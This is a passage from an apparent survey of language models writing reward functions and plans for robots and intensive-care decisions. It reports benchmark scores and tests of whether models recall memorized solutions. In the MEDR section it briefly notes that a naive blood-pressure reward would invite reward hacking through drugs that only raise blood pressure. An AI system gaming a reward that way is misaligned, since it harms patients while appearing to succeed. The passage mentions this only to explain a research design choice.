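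Models' perception of scenes is improving faster. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, asked models multiple-choice questions about direction, distance and size in household scenes. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.1% correctly from a single view and 74.4% when it had to combine several views, compared with 64.7% and 63.2% for GPT-5. Random guessing would score 25%. A robot that misjudges one spatial relation in five will still often reach for the wrong object.

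*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three levels of help on five kitchen tasks: basic sensors, added software for finding and grasping objects, and the exact positions of objects and fixtures. More help raised most models' scores but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes slightly lowered its scores. Object states added 17 points in *Embodied First Exam*, but the tasks there were harder and more varied. Astra can probably find a kettle on a counter unaided and still benefit from exact coordinates in other tasks. In *RLE-Bench*'s mechanical design tasks, such as designing a mobile base for a robot arm, no model consistently made sound choices when the physical consequences were delayed or indirect.

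### Medical facts and a patient's wishes

Language models are trained on a vast amount of medical text, so medicine is a good place to test whether domain knowledge is enough to write a reward. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) didn't rely on the model's medical knowledge alone when they had it write rewards for three decisions in intensive care: fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, ventilator settings, and the dose of continuous dialysis.

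1. Software summarizes every measurement in the hospital records, including how often it is missing and how strongly it goes with death and with treatment.
2. The model picks the measurements that matter for the disease and explains why. It does this several times, the system takes a vote, and clinicians check the choices and the reasons.
3. The model writes several reward functions in a form that the researchers fixed in advance.
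4. The system scores each function on past patients, for example by how well the total reward goes with survival, and keeps the one with the best balance of scores.

The fixed form is roughly

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ is a health score for the patient's state, in which older measurements count for less, and C(a) is the cost of the treatment. The first two terms have the same form as potential-based shaping, but here they are the main reward rather than an addition to an existing one, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues chose this form because a simpler rule, such as a point whenever blood pressure is between 70 and 80, would invite reward hacking through drugs that only raise blood pressure.

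Policies trained on these rewards scored 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% above the clinicians' decisions on the three problems. These are estimates from old records, since nobody could try the policies on patients. Such estimates become unreliable when a policy favours treatments that doctors rarely gave, because few records show how those treatments turned out.

The model could contribute a lot here, because textbooks explain which measurements matter in sepsis. They are much less help with λ, which sets how much harsh treatment to accept for an improvement in health. Patients differ about that, and a patient may change their mind after a week on a ventilator. `RISK` in Hearts and the speed of the pot in the kitchen robot example are the same kind of number. A better model will guess closer to what most people want, but a particular person may want something different.

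### Knowledge or memory of the answer

Some of the success may come from models repeating published solutions. LIBERO, the benchmark behind ASPIRE's tabletop tasks, dates from 2023, and people have published programs and reward functions for many standard robot tasks. A newer model is more likely to have seen them in training. If it is repeating one, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new instruction.

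Recall is part of what the model is meant to contribute. When it uses the fact that moka pots have handles, it supplies exactly the knowledge that FOO lacked. The objection applies when the model reproduces a memorized solution to the test.

Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing the words used to describe a puzzle. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, an arm picks up, puts down, stacks and unstacks blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists one version in which the four actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Conventional planning software does equally well on both puzzles because it ignores what the words mean.

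Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the vocabulary. A language model's valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary words to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports scores of 0% for language models that plan directly on renamed problems.

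The strongest models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, some very large, from eight planning domains, then replaced every name with a random string. Software checked every plan.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
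| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Within a couple of years, the loss from renaming fell from total to about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized the puzzle despite the renaming, for instance identifying Sokoban from the pattern of pushing boxes on a grid, but only in four of the eight domains. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its performance depended mainly on recognition, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognize. The domains differ in other ways too, but this is fairly good evidence against memory as the main explanation.

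These puzzles come with a complete formal description of what every action does. Advice comes with no such description, so renaming "moka pot" to a random string would remove information that the program needs. The results therefore show that recent models can reason from stated rules without familiar words, but they don't measure how well a model fills in unstated information. Added constraints may also matter. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), four models coped with nonsense names, but adding constraints to the renamed problems cut their performance by two thirds or more. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test the newer models on renamed problems with added constraints.

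For robot programs, the best reply to the objection is how the models solved the tasks. In one of LIBERO's published demonstrations, a person gets the book under the shelf by holding its top edge, tilting it and sliding it in. None of the four models did this. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each pushed the book while it lay flat, and they used different methods on the blocked plate task, where Astra lifted the plate over the clutter. Wang and colleagues built nine of the 35 groups of tasks in *Embodied First Exam* from scratch, and removed the expert policies and demonstrations from the ones they adapted. Removing these keeps an agent from copying a solution from its own computer, but the model may still have seen one in training.

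The evidence on reward code is thinner. Searching the training text for the published reward functions would be a direct check, but the companies behind the leading models don't release that text. Eureka's benchmarks were too new for GPT-4 to have seen much of them, but that argument doesn't hold for a model trained in 2026. In the BIRD experiments, Claude Opus 5's rewards didn't train better policies when they were closer to the benchmarks' own, as they should have if the model had been copying and gaining from it. DrEureka's yoga-ball task had no human-written reward to copy, and it remains one of the few such tasks where the resulting policy ran on a real robot.
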